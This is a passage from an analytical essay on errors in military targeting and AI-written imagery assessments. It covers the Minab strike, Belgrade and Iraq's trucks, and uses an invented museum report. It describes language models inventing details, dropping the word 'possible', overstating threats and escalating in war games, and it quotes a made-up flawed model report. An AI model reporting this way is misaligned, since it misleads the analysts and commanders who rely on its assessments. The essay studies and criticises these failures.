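Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the attack, with more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, left less time to confirm them. CNN's sources said that analysts couldn't update all the information before the strikes began. Lack of time is a serious explanation, but it is a weaker excuse on the first day of a war than later on, because the United States and Israel chose when to start and the school was in a fixed location.

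A rough calculation suggests that a basic check was feasible. If an analyst needed an hour to compare each of 1,000 sites with a recent image and a public map, 25 analysts could finish in one 40-hour week. The New York Times reports that the military's regional commands have dozens or even hundreds of DIA and NGA analysts. They had other work, and planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks. Full vetting also takes much longer than an hour, but at Minab an hour would probably have been enough to find the playground or the website.

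Such a check could also have delayed the attack or taken analysts away from mobile missiles. An obvious compromise would have been to strike the sites with recently confirmed functions first and leave the others until somebody had looked at them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, so by 2017 it was hard to find people to do the work.

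### The embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. According to the New York Times, the CIA had relied on outdated maps and poor analysis when it identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners ordered the strike, assuming that the CIA had verified the site.

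The embassy had never been the arms agency's headquarters, so the CIA had the wrong building, whereas the record for Minab described the right building but was years out of date. In both cases, the people who received the label assumed it had already been checked. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that the upkeep of databases had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin".

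The Belgrade embassy bombing shows that this kind of mistake can happen without AI, but it doesn't show that the software used in 2026 was blameless. The embassy was the only target the CIA nominated in that campaign, whereas Maven helped planners process more than a thousand in a day. Checking old records becomes more important as a system can turn more of them into recommendations.

### Tracing a label to its source

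A reader can test any threat assessment by finding out when someone last confirmed the site's function. The report's date doesn't show this, and neither does the date someone last opened or edited the record. At Minab, analysts reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, so a "last reviewed" field could have shown a recent date beside a function from before 2016. If the report doesn't say when someone last confirmed the function, the reader should treat the listed function as old.

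The record should also have been confirmed by a named office that examined the site and can explain its conclusion. Citing "the database" or "the system" isn't enough, because both only pass on what someone entered. Even for the school, a person who knew the targeting process could only narrow responsibility down to two organisations. If nobody can say which office maintains a record, there is a good chance that it hasn't been maintained.

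The confirmation needs to come from a source that could have shown the label to be wrong. A recent image can do this if the analyst compares it with older ones and looks for new walls, gates or playgrounds. A school's website, a public map or someone who knows the town can also do this. Any of these sources can be wrong. A map entry may be out of date or deliberately false, and a building without an entry isn't necessarily military. But a conflict between a public map and a target database is a good reason to stop and check, and some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could search for such conflicts automatically.

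Finally, the reader should ask where an analyst who disagreed would have recorded the disagreement, and whether anyone searched there. A report of "no contrary information" may be based on only one database. In the Minab case, the contrary information had existed for almost seven years in a tool that the people choosing targets didn't see.

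## How a written assessment can claim more than the image shows

The text of an automated imagery report can be wrong even if every detection is correct. A language model that turns a list of detections into prose has to add details the list doesn't contain, such as what the vehicles are doing and why they are there. It draws these from patterns in its training text. If that text was mainly past intelligence reports, most of the sites it described were presumably military.

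### A museum described as a missile battery

In this invented example, a missile battery closed in 1991 and later became a museum, with four old launchers on its pads. A satellite photographs it on Sunday 14 June 2026. The detection software finds six round pads (score 0.97), a low building in the middle (0.95), four "possible launchers" (0.62 each) and five long vehicles near the gate (0.88), which are visitors' coaches. The target database lists the place as a surface-to-air missile site, a function last confirmed in 1988. A language model receives the detections and the database entry, but not the image, and writes:

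> The site is an active surface-to-air missile battery. Four launchers are on their pads and ready to fire. Camouflage netting covers a command vehicle beside the central building. Supply vehicles at the gate show that the unit is expanding. The battery is there to keep aircraft away from the coast. Imagery and database records independently confirm its function. The threat is high, and we recommend continued monitoring.

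A reader can check whether an assessment claims more than the image shows by comparing the text with the list of detections and labeling each sentence as a detection, a reasonable inference from the detections, or an assumption.

| Sentence | Seen | Inferred | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active missile battery | Six round pads around a building | Someone built it as a missile battery | It is still in use |
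| Four launchers ready to fire | Four long objects on the pads | They are launchers | They work and have missiles and crews |
| Netting over a command vehicle | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |
| Supply vehicles, unit expanding | Five long vehicles near the gate | They have business at the site | They are military and bring supplies |
| There to keep aircraft away | Nothing | A working battery here could reach aircraft near the coast | Someone intends to use it that way |
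| Two independent confirmations | A layout that fits the database entry | The entry was once right | It is still right, and the sources are independent |
| High threat, keep monitoring | Nothing | Nothing | There is a threat to monitor |

The words most likely to make someone act, such as "active", "ready" and "expanding", all depend on the last column. A reader can't tell this from the text alone, because it describes the invented netting the same way as the real pads.

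### Invented detail

The model may have added the netting and the command vehicle because reports on missile batteries often mention them. Tehrani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterInsight*, found the same problem while building a test of how well AI models assess buildings after floods, fires and earthquakes. They gave language models a short text summary of each satellite scene, including how many buildings there were and how many were damaged, and asked for a report. Some early drafts were fluent but contained unsupported details of the disaster, overstated the damage or gave generic recommendations. The models had only text at this stage, so these errors can't have come from misreading an image.

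The researchers then told the model to use only the facts supplied and not to add casualties, financial losses or named events. They don't report how often the errors occurred before or after this change, so it is unclear how much the instructions helped.

They also had to stop the model from misusing gaps in the data. One of their summaries covered a scene with 51 buildings but gave the use of only three, two homes and a shop. A report that called the place "mainly residential" would be generalising from two houses. Six of the buildings had no damage rating, and a careless report could easily count them as undamaged. A threat assessment would make the same mistake if it said a site had no civilian use when there was no information on civilian use.

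Invented detail is hard to measure automatically. Tehrani and colleagues scored reports by how closely their wording and meaning matched a reference report, which a language model had also written. Extra training raised one model's score for shared phrases from 3.1 to 19.5 out of 100. But "four buildings destroyed" and "forty buildings destroyed" share nearly all their words, and the researchers treat such scores as approximate. A buyer would learn more from the number of unsupported statements per report, counted by people who can see the image and the detections.

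### The lost "possible"

The detector in the museum example labelled four objects "possible launchers", each with a score of 0.62, but the report lists four launchers, without the word "possible". If the scores were well calibrated and the four errors independent, the chance that all four objects were launchers would be 0.62⁴, or about 15 per cent. But the objects look alike, so the detector is probably right about all of them or wrong about all of them, and the chance is closer to 62 per cent. The objects are in fact launchers, but the model had no grounds for presenting that as certain.

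The word "possible" can drop out of an assessment in several ways. The detection software may pass on labels without their scores, or a model may cut the word when it shortens a draft. The system's designers can also rule out doubtful answers from the start. In *Vision–Language Models in GeoAI Systems*, Gollapalli, Reich and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether disused industrial sites had changed between two satellite images. Their first instructions allowed the model to answer "can't decide", and it often did. It probably gave that answer too often, since people who examined 2,112 of the image pairs were undecided about only four.

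The final instructions removed "can't decide" as an answer and allowed only "yes" or "no", with high or medium confidence. Readers could still look for weak guesses among the answers marked medium confidence. Under these instructions, the model reported a change at 36 per cent of the unchanged sites in the most ambiguous group. On a later set of images, it mostly made the opposite error, missing 17 of 25 real changes. The instructions had also changed in other ways, so these figures don't show how many errors came from removing "can't decide".

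Four of the 200 image pairs in the later set produced no answer because the provider's content filter blocked them, although the pictures were harmless. Gollapalli and colleagues counted these separately. Recording them as "no change" would report a finding that the model never gave.

### From form to purpose, and from capability to intent

The pads are good evidence that someone built the site as a missile battery, but they don't show how it is used today. Tehrani and colleagues tested how well models recognise a building's function, using labels from OpenStreetMap. Their eight categories included homes, schools, medical buildings and industry, but not military buildings. After extra training, the two best models each classified 93.3 per cent of the buildings correctly.

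That result looks better than it is because most of the buildings were homes. A fairer measure is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each type of building, then averages the scores so that schools count as much as homes. The two models scored 37 and 24 out of 100. For comparison, if 90 per cent of buildings were homes, a program that always answered "home" would score about 12.

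The test used open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may do better. Only about 14 per cent of the buildings had a usable label, so the test provides little evidence about the rest. Still, the models were weak where errors would do the most harm. Schools near a base are rare compared with houses, so a model can miss nearly all of them and still have high overall accuracy.

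The sentence about keeping aircraft away from the coast goes further, because it describes what someone plans to do with a battery, not just what the battery could do. A range calculation can support a claim about capability, but a claim about intent needs other evidence, such as orders, exercises or past behaviour, and the model's input included none.

Each step in such a chain also lowers the probability of the whole. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a site is a missile battery, a 70 per cent chance that it is active if so, and an 80 per cent chance that an active battery there would fire on passing aircraft. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50 per cent. A sentence such as "this active battery threatens aircraft" makes all three claims without showing how uncertain they are in combination.

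### One source counted twice

The museum report cites the imagery and the database as independent confirmations, but the model already had the database's label when it interpreted the pads. The label acted like a leading question. If it had been "museum", the model might well have described the same detections as an outdoor exhibition.

This is easy to test by running the model again without the database entry, and then with a false one. If the function it reports for the site changes each time, the model was repeating the label, and the imagery didn't confirm anything. If it keeps describing a missile battery, the layout supports that description, but not the word "active".

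### No other explanation, and a recommendation regardless

The report doesn't mention any civilian use that would fit the same detections. Asking the model for one is sensible but not enough, because it can probably write an equally fluent civilian story about a real battery. A civilian explanation is useful only if it predicts something the military one doesn't. If the site is a museum, the launchers should stay in place for months and the long vehicles should come on visiting days. An analyst can check older images for both.

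The final recommendation may reflect the report's format more than the site. The long reports in *DisasterInsight* always include sections on safety and response priorities, so a model has to write both even for an undamaged village. Tehrani and colleagues added a rule to keep these sections brief when no building was affected. A threat assessment with a required "recommended action" field has the same problem, especially if "none" isn't an option.

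The earlier check with known civilian sites applies here too. If the system also recommends monitoring a sewage works and an empty field, its recommendation carries no information about the site being assessed.

Models also seem to be poor at setting priorities. When Tehrani and colleagues asked models to rank marked buildings by how urgently each needed a response, the best model was right 38 per cent of the time. That figure is rough, because the published scores are consistent with a test of only 42 questions.

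### How often models guess

How much a model invents depends partly on what it does when it doesn't know something. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. The company takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. It calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" is a plainer name.

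In November 2026, the guessing rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 per cent. Its stronger successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rate of 11 per cent at its launch in October, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 4 per cent on medium effort, so the rate may depend on the effort setting as well as the model.

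A guessing rate of 59 per cent means that a model gives wrong answers to 59 per cent of the questions it does not answer correctly and leaves the rest unanswered. If it answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30 and leave about 12 unanswered. Roughly one in five of the answers it gave would then be wrong, not 59 per cent.

A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2, while LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a guessing rate of 8 per cent. Guessing rates can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These figures came from an earlier version of the test with easier questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the November ones.

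Leading models differ more than tenfold in how readily they guess on these questions, so an agency that replaces one language model with another could get many more invented details, or many fewer, from the same detections. The questions test recall of facts, not the reading of satellite images, so the rates don't measure how often a model would add camouflage netting to its description of a museum.

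### Whether models lean towards escalation

A model might also exaggerate threats because it tends to treat conflict as likely. Johansson and Riihonen cite research in which language models escalated conflicts unpredictably in war games. The researchers warned against trusting AI with real military or diplomatic decisions. If the same tendency affects written assessments, models would use words like "high threat" in reports on harmless sites.

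There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to imagery reports. In a war game, the model chooses a country's next move, whereas in an imagery report it describes a place. Games also encourage dramatic moves because nobody suffers the consequences. Human players may escalate for the same reason, so it is hard to call a model unusually aggressive without comparing it with people playing the same game. The research also predates Johansson and Riihonen's paper of May 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Johansson and Riihonen see some value in unpredictable models for training exercises, because real adversaries don't always behave logically either.

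Testing the reporting system itself would be more informative. A tester could submit the same detections several times, changing only the country's name or adding a line about rising tension. Some change in the threat level would be reasonable, since missile batteries are more common in some countries than in others. But the description of what is on the ground should stay the same. If the report calls launchers "ready to fire" only after the country's name changes, the model is adding a claim that the detections don't support.

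### The American standard for analytic writing

US intelligence agencies have had rules against most of these errors since 2007. Congress had demanded better standards after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. The current version (2015) comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The directive was written for human analysts and doesn't mention AI, but its requirements work well as a checklist for AI-written text.

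Analysts must separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments, much as the museum table does. They must describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is, and assess plausible alternative explanations. They should also name signs that would change their minds. For probability, they must choose from a fixed set of terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
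|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, a site that is "likely" to be military could have up to a 45 per cent chance of being civilian, and even "almost certain" allows a 5 per cent chance of error. If analysts used "almost certain" correctly to describe 1,000 targets as military, between 10 and 50 of them would be civilian. The earlier example set the threshold for a strike at 99 per cent, which is at the very top of the scale, so "almost certain" is too imprecise to show that a site meets it.

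The directive distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an event or fact is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability term in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse the two. For example, the chance that a coin lands heads is only even, but anyone who has examined the coin can have high confidence in that estimate.

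Intelligence officers have also struggled to separate likelihood from confidence. In a critique based on information up to April 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) criticized the directive for not defining confidence levels. Agencies used different criteria, and most products seemed to settle on "moderate". The university also noted that likelihood and confidence are not fully separable, since the same evidence affects both. For instance, it would make no sense to call an invasion almost certain and then express low confidence in that judgment. In 1976 the DIA tried using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for trust in the sources, but later dropped the experiment.

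Detection software uses "confidence" in yet another sense. The 0.97 for the museum's pads is a score for the label "pad". It doesn't measure the probability that the site is military or the quality of the evidence for that. A report that turns the score into "high confidence that this is an active battery" presents a label score as a judgment about the evidence, and applies it to what the site is used for instead of to the pads.

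### The museum report rewritten

Suppose an analyst finds two older images of the site and rewrites the report along these lines:

> This site, built as a missile battery, is unlikely to be in military use now (about a 30 per cent chance). We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on three images and nobody has confirmed the site's function since 1988. Images from 10 August 2025, 4 March 2026 and 14 June 2026 show six round pads, a central building and four long objects, possibly launchers, in the same positions each time. Long vehicles were near the gate in the August and June images, both taken on Sundays, but not in the March image, taken on a Wednesday. The best civilian explanation is a museum with old launchers on display and coaches bringing visitors. We assume a working unit would probably have moved its launchers within ten months. If the long objects move, or if vehicles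 carrying missiles appear, military use becomes more likely. We suggest checking public maps and websites for a museum at this location before ordering more images.

The 30 per cent comes from Bayes' rule, with invented figures. Suppose two in three old batteries with intact pads are still in military use, which gives odds of 2 to 1. Also suppose launchers stay in the same positions across three such images at 20 per cent of working batteries and 90 per cent of sites no longer in military use. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, lowers them to 0.44 to 1, a probability of 31 per cent. The analyst left the coaches out of the calculation because nobody knows how often working batteries have weekend visitors.

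The rewritten report still doesn't identify the museum, because the images don't show its name. But it recommends a search that would probably find the museum within a minute, whereas the original recommended watching the site indefinitely.

The revised assessment is also longer, and a commander with hundreds of reports to read may prefer the original. Putting the main judgment first, as the directive requires, helps. So does giving a definite figure, in line with the directive's rule that analysts should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. A report that hedged every sentence with "possibly" would be safe from criticism but of little use. A definite figure also lets an agency check its calibration later. If half of the sites given a 30 per cent chance of being military turn out to be so, its reports have understated the danger.

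## What a wrong label does to later surveillance

Suppose an agency accepts the first version of the museum report, which assigns a high threat level and recommends continued monitoring. The agency adds the museum to a watch list, and satellites photograph it far more often, leaving less attention for other sites. The extra images may expose the mistake, but they can also make the label look better supported than it is.

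### How one detection orders more images

Planet Labs, a satellite company, describes the usual form of tip and cue. Hundreds of small satellites photograph the Earth every day. A change in those pictures is the tip, and analysts then point a higher-resolution satellite at the place, which is the cue. EarthDaily's *Tip and Cue for Defense* advertises a version with less human involvement, in which detections that meet a reliability threshold start a "semi-automated assessment" that can order a high-resolution image.

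Weissman, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*, describe a fully automatic loop, which they demonstrate on ships off the US East Coast. Each tip has a place, a time and a priority score between 0 and 1:

priority = *α* × deviation + (1 − *α*) × urgency

Deviation is how far an observation departs from what the software expected, urgency is how soon a new image is needed, and the operator chooses the weight *α*. A scheduling program then picks the most valuable set of images that the satellites have time to take. Detection software and a vision-language model analyse these images, and the system writes a report that can generate new tips.

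Neither part of the score measures whether a site's label is right. The system can check its images of ships against the identity and position they broadcast by radio, but a fenced compound sends no such signal. Once a report has labelled the compound a missile battery, every coach at the gate can count as military activity.

Both companies say that tip and cue reduces false alarms. That is plausible when a sharper image can reveal the mistake, for instance by showing that a suspicious blur is a greenhouse. It would probably help less with the museum, where a sharper image would show real launchers on real pads.

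The extra images of the museum also take satellite time away from other sites. Suppose the agency can take 400 sharp images a month and normally takes four of each of 100 sites. If it raises the museum to 40, the other 99 sites get about 3.6 each, a loss few people would notice. If it does the same for five wrongly labelled sites, the other 95 get about two each, and if it does so for ten, the other 90 get none.

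Suppose one of the neglected sites is a real battery that brings a launcher into the open on one day in ten. Four images taken on random days have a 34 per cent chance of showing the launcher at least once. The false alarm at the museum lowers that chance to 19 per cent by reducing the four images to two.

### Why more images bring more sightings

Imagine that a delivery truck is visible at the museum on 10 per cent of days, both before and after the agency starts watching it closely. The monthly figures would look like this:

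| | 4 images | 40 images |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of truck sightings | 0.4 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one sighting | 34% | 99% |
| Average sightings per image | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A report that "truck sightings have risen tenfold" would be correct but misleading, because the museum is no busier than before. Reporting sightings per image, along with the number of images, fixes this. "Four sightings in 40 images, compared with none in four" is much less alarming than "four sightings, compared with none". It also shows how little the agency knew about the earlier period. Even if a truck had been there on half of all days, all four images would have missed it in one month out of 16.

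Comparing the museum with other civilian sites can mislead an analyst in the same way. If those sites get only four images a month, the analyst will see a truck at about a third of the sites, but will almost certainly see one at the museum. Trucks then seem nearly three times as common at the museum, the suspected battery, as at the other sites, even though they are equally common at both.

Every new image also gives the detection software another chance to make a mistake. If the false-alarm rate is 2 per cent per image and errors are independent, an ordinary civilian site has an 8 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in four images and a 55 per cent chance in 40. An analyst who sees the site flagged again may take the new flag as confirmation of the first.

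Sightings per image can also mislead if activity at the site triggers the images. Suppose a satellite takes a close-up within an hour whenever a daily scan detects a truck. Almost every close-up will contain a truck, and the sighting rate will appear to jump from 10 per cent to nearly 100. A fair comparison uses only images taken on a fixed schedule, on the same days of the week and at similar sharpness.

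Frequent images can also correct a label. If the launchers haven't moved in 40 images, that is good evidence that the site is a museum. But somebody has to count the images in which nothing happened. If trucks appear in four of the 40, a system that stores only detections will keep those four and discard the other 36.

### The trucks in Iraq

US intelligence agencies appear to have mistaken more imaging for more activity in 2002. In a joint assessment for policymakers that October, they judged that Iraq had restarted production of mustard gas and nerve agents, and that it probably had 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the previous year. Their earlier estimate had been 10 to 100 tons, with no evidence of large-scale production. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, a chapter of the presidential commission's 2005 report on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction,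 found that the judgment about new production was based mainly on satellite images of trucks.

From March 2002, the images showed trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots. At about 11 sites, analysts saw signs that some of the loads might be chemical weapons. The most important sign was the "Samarra-type" truck, a distinctive tanker they associated with Iraq's chemical shipments in the late 1980s and the Gulf War. They also saw unusual security, which they linked to a unit they believed guarded such weapons. At one or more sites, someone had levelled the topsoil, perhaps to hide traces.

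The analysts took the tankers as a sign of chemical weapons. They inferred from the large number of shipments that Iraq had already distributed the weapons to its forces, and concluded that it must have restarted production within the past year. Both conclusions depended on the tankers being a sign of chemical weapons, and the other evidence was thin. No report from a human source was rated highly reliable, and only six were rated moderately reliable. One CIA analyst said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from confidence about biological weapons. The biological weapons case relied almost entirely on "Curveball", a source who had made up his story.

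Imaging of Iraq had also changed. Until 2000, it mainly supported military operations in the no-fly zones. Imaging aimed at suspected weapons programmes more than doubled in 2001 and 2002. The United States expanded it over Baghdad and suspect sites in March 2002. Analysts began to see the new truck activity that same month, and not all of them knew about the expansion.

At sites that satellites had already photographed regularly, analysts had an earlier level to compare with, so an increase could have been real. Satellites hadn't regularly covered one of the most important sites, the Al Musayyib Barracks, because nobody had previously linked it to chemical or biological weapons. The analysts therefore had no baseline for the barracks, but they still concluded that traffic there had grown.

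The WMD Commission says only that the apparent increase "may have been" due, at least in part, to the extra images. Its chapter gives no counts of images or trucks, so outsiders can't calculate sightings per image. But the analysts clearly needed those counts, and some didn't know they lacked them. They might have found out by phoning the people who scheduled the satellites.

After the invasion, investigators thoroughly inspected the two sites with the strongest signs of chemical shipments and found no chemical munitions at either. NGA re-examined the images of Al Musayyib with information from the site's former commanders and concluded that they showed ordinary maintenance and supply work. The soil levelling could also have been routine. The commission suggested that analysts should have considered whether the tankers were for water or firefighting. Investigators concluded that Iraq had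 destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed.

The commission thought it was reasonable, given Iraq's history, to suspect that the country still had some chemical capability. But it criticized analysts for letting that suspicion become a presumption, which led some of them to treat contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. More images couldn't easily correct such a belief, since analysts could take an empty depot to mean that the Iraqis had hidden the weapons well.

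Software should make this mistake easier to avoid than it was in 2002. Every image has a date and a catalogue entry, so a program can print the number of images beside the number of sightings. A reader who gets a report of "increased activity" without both numbers should ask for them.

### How a label spreads and why it stays

Other offices usually copy a watch-list label into their own databases, map layers and briefings, often without the doubts that came with it. The WMD Commission noticed a related problem in the president's daily briefing, where frequent reports on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from the same source.

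Withdrawing information is harder than distributing it. The DIA had circulated reports from a source who turned out to be a fabricator, but it didn't make sure others stopped using them. The source's claims appeared in the October 2002 assessment. They appeared again in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council, almost a year after the source had been officially discredited. The agencies had no uniform rule for recalling such reports. In another case, the CIA began recalling a fabricator's reports in March 2003 and didn't finish until February 2004.

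Those cases involved human sources, but an image label has the same weakness. Suppose five databases have copied the museum's label, and each has a 90 per cent chance of deleting it when a correction arrives. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 41 per cent.

A wrong label often goes uncorrected because nothing prompts anyone to look at the site. A detection above a threshold creates a tip, but a month with little activity usually doesn't. In 2020 Maxar, promoting a tip-and-cue product, wrote that analysts monitored thousands of sites a day and that software could direct them to the ones that needed their skills. This is a sensible use of their time, but it means a wrongly labelled site where nothing changes may go unexamined for years.

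Analysts also have an incentive to leave the label alone. They may get the blame if they remove it and the site turns out to be a real battery, but nobody counts the satellite time wasted by keeping a wrong label. Even an analyst who spots the error may have nowhere useful to report it, as happened with the school in Minab.

A wrong label can also end up in the training data for the next model, where it has more effect if the site has been photographed often. Suppose a developer collects every image of sites labelled "missile battery", and these sites are 20 real batteries with four images each and one mislabelled museum with 40. The museum then supplies 40 of the 120 images, a third of the model's examples of a battery. If the test images come from the same collection, the test won't reveal the error, because it will count "missile battery" as the right answer for the museum.

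Software can find some bad labels. Cleanlab's *Automated Correction of Satellite Imagery Data* reports 281 label problems in a collection of satellite images that researchers have cited more than 1,400 times. Cleanlab sells the software, so the number partly serves to promote it, but mistakes in such collections are common. Such software generally looks for labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest. It would have more trouble with the museum, which looks like a battery and has the same wrong label in all 40 of its images.

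An expiry date on each label would help more. The label would change to "unconfirmed" after a set time unless someone confirmed the site's function from new evidence. Changing the label is safer than deleting the entry, because a busy office will sometimes fail to renew a correct label. The agency would also need a record of who received each label so it could send them corrections. It should keep unconfirmed sites out of training data.

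### MizarVision's labelled images

A published label is even harder to withdraw, because anyone can copy it. In early 2026, the Chinese company MizarVision posted satellite images of US forces in the Middle East in which AI had labelled aircraft and equipment. The company owns no satellites and analyses commercially available images, according to FlightGlobal. Its posts showed F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base, a missile-defence battery in Jordan, Patriot batteries around Al Udeid air base in Qatar and the movements of two US aircraft carriers. In the week before the war, it posted labelled images of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia at least six times, according to *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026), a report for Australia's ABC News. It also posted images of an Iranian drone carrier and the route of an Australian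 frigate, HMAS Toowoomba.

Outsiders have confirmed a few of these details. Aris (2026), in *China's high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance*, reports that the trade magazine Aviation Week confirmed that one labelled image showed more than a dozen US aircraft. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) told ABC's journalists that the frigate had crossed the Taiwan Strait on 20 and 21 February, which is consistent with the journalists' report that MizarVision had shown it there on 20 February.

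None of these accounts mentions a wrong label, but nobody seems to have published an error rate. The task was also easier than judging what a compound is for. Most of the large aircraft at Prince Sultan that week were presumably military, so the software mainly had to identify their type. MizarVision sometimes inferred an aircraft's purpose too. It followed a US patrol plane to an area of the Arabian Sea and wrote that the plane was "suspected" of protecting a carrier. The company at least presented this as an inference.

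The origin of the pictures is disputed. Hu Bo, a Chinese analyst quoted by Pekingnology, said they came from American and European satellites. Vantor told FlightGlobal that it doesn't sell images to Chinese entities. MizarVision described its sources only as diverse, so readers can't easily check the pictures against an operator's archive. Analysts can use an image's content and time to estimate roughly where the satellite was, then compare that position with public orbits.

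Iran attacked several places that MizarVision had posted images of, but no public evidence establishes that the posts caused any attack. A DIA source told Zwartz and Calderwood that the Pentagon believed Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using the images to help choose targets, and a second US government source confirmed that this was the classified assessment. Neither source's evidence is public. In the first days of the war, FlightGlobal said it was unclear whether Iran had used the images.

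Iran struck Prince Sultan less than 48 hours after a MizarVision post on 27 February, seriously wounding a US service member who later died. The timing suggests a possible link, but the war had begun in between, and large air bases are hard to hide. Iranian strikes damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at US sites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026). With so many hits, some overlap with MizarVision's posts was likely anyway. The DIA source said that specific equipment became a target after the company identified it. A better test would be whether Iran hit labelled aircraft and radars more often than similar unlabelled ones nearby.

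In May the United States sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese companies, The Earth Eye and Chang Guang. The U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses MizarVision of publishing images of US military activity, The Earth Eye of providing satellite images to Iran, and Chang Guang of collecting images in response to Iranian requests. If the accusations against The Earth Eye and Chang Guang are right, Iran had more direct sources than social media. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* calls the charges against MizarVision and Chang Guang vague. China's foreign ministry said that the images came from open sources and that publishing them was routine market practice. According to Liu, MizarVision has treated the sanctions as a badge of honour in its recruitment.

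OECD's *Chinese AI Startup Publishes Satellite Intelligence on US Military in Middle East*, an entry in a database of harm involving AI, gives the affair a doubtful label. The entry, whose text the site marks as AI-generated, states that direct causation "is not confirmed", but then calls the system's use "pivotal in the chain of events" and classifies the posts as an incident rather than a potential hazard. Anyone who searches the database by category will see that classification without the caveat about causation.

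### Limits on commercial images

Concern that Iran was using commercial images also led American suppliers to restrict them. In March 2026 Planet Labs delayed new images of the region by 96 hours and then by 14 days. The longer delay covered all of Iran, nearby allied bases, the Gulf states and existing conflict zones, according to Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*. In early April, at the US government's request, the company began withholding images taken on or after 9 March and said it expected to continue until the war ended, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

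Vantor introduced limits even earlier and said no government had required them. It told The Spokesman-Review (*Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*) that it would not delay images of Iran for journalists in its news programme, but that it never gave news outlets pictures of US or allied forces. A company can make such a decision voluntarily and still feel pressure, since the US government is these suppliers' largest customer.

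SatNews (2026) reported in July that Planet had lifted its limits after almost four months. However, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a November opinion piece in the New York Times, says that Planet had only partially restored access. The later account is probably more reliable because Ollie Ballinger, who co-wrote the opinion piece, works with such images as an analyst.

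Before the limits, journalists had made good use of the images. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on 2 March CNN published a picture of a destroyed operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six Americans, before the Pentagon gave details of the attack. Other images showed that strikes had hit civilian sites in Iran and that US bases had suffered more damage than the government had acknowledged.

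Aid groups and researchers lost access too. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that the limits make it harder to investigate possible war crimes, judge whether refugee camps are safe, assess what displaced people need and monitor Iran's nuclear programme. Ballinger's tool for tracking destruction in Gaza combines images from the European Space Agency with sharper American ones. Without the American images, outsiders may know that a building is gone but not whether it was a depot or a clinic.

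Protecting soldiers might justify these harms, but it is unclear how much the limits did so. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, told the New York Times that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. If so, Iran could still buy images while many journalists and aid groups went without. The American limits may still have made images slower or more expensive to get, which could matter for a target that moves every few hours.

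A short delay is easier to defend than an indefinite ban. A picture of a parked aircraft may be useless to an attacker after two weeks, but a picture of a school wall or playground is still good evidence of what the building is for. Even a short delay would harm the work of aid workers who need to know which roads are open today, so they would need an exemption.

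## What the rules require when a site's use is in doubt

The laws of war require people who plan or carry out attacks to check what a target is, and to presume that schools and similar places are civilian when their use is in doubt. Analysts and software usually label a site much earlier, often in peacetime, and very little law covers that stage. For example, keeping a museum on a watch list by mistake breaks no obvious rule, although bombing it could break several.

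### The presumption and the duty to verify

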